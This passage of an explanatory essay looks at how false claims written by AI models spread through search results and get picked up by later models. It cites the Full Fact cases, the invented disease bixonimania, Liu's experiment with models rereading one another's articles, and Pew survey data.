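Full Fact (2023) described a similar case in which Google highlighted a claim from the website Emergent Mind that no African country has a name beginning with K, although Kenya does. Another highlighted claim, that eating glass has health benefits, also seems to have come from the site, but Full Fact could not confirm that ChatGPT had written it. These cases show that search engines can spread such errors, but not how often they do.

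Chatbots can also repeat false claims that came from people rather than from earlier models. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* describes how ChatGPT and other chatbots came to mention bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team had invented. Because the researchers planted this error, it is evidence for only the last part of the loop, in which a model picks up a false claim and repeats it.

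In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) measured what happens when models keep reading one another's articles. Four models wrote short articles about 12 facts over five rounds. Every writer received six items with a false account, two with the correct one, and some background. From the third round, some writers also received the two articles from the previous round, and others instead received outside material, three-quarters of it false.

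By the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 7.3 percentage points more of the articles when models were given earlier articles, but explicit endorsement of the claim was 8.3 points lower. Models tended to report the falsehood as something people say, without accepting or rejecting it, so the false detail remained available to the next writer. Similarly, a page that mentions the swimming rule as a common belief could keep it in circulation.

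When Liu removed the false details from the returned articles, the next articles repeated the errors about as often as before, perhaps because the outside items were still supplying the same falsehoods. The proportion of false items was also much higher than in the text on most famous myths, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is on the web.

Many people now see machine-written answers without opening a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. If a summary draws on a machine-written page, readers may mistake the agreement between two models for independent confirmation.

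Nobody seems to have traced a false piece of advice from one model's output through a pretraining corpus to a later model's answers. Tracing the swimming rule this way would be nearly impossible, because a later model could have learnt it from a century of human writing. The claim that eggs melt would be a better marker. Researchers could count how often it appears in open corpora from before and after 2023, then train two models on the same data, removing the pages that repeat the claim for one of them.
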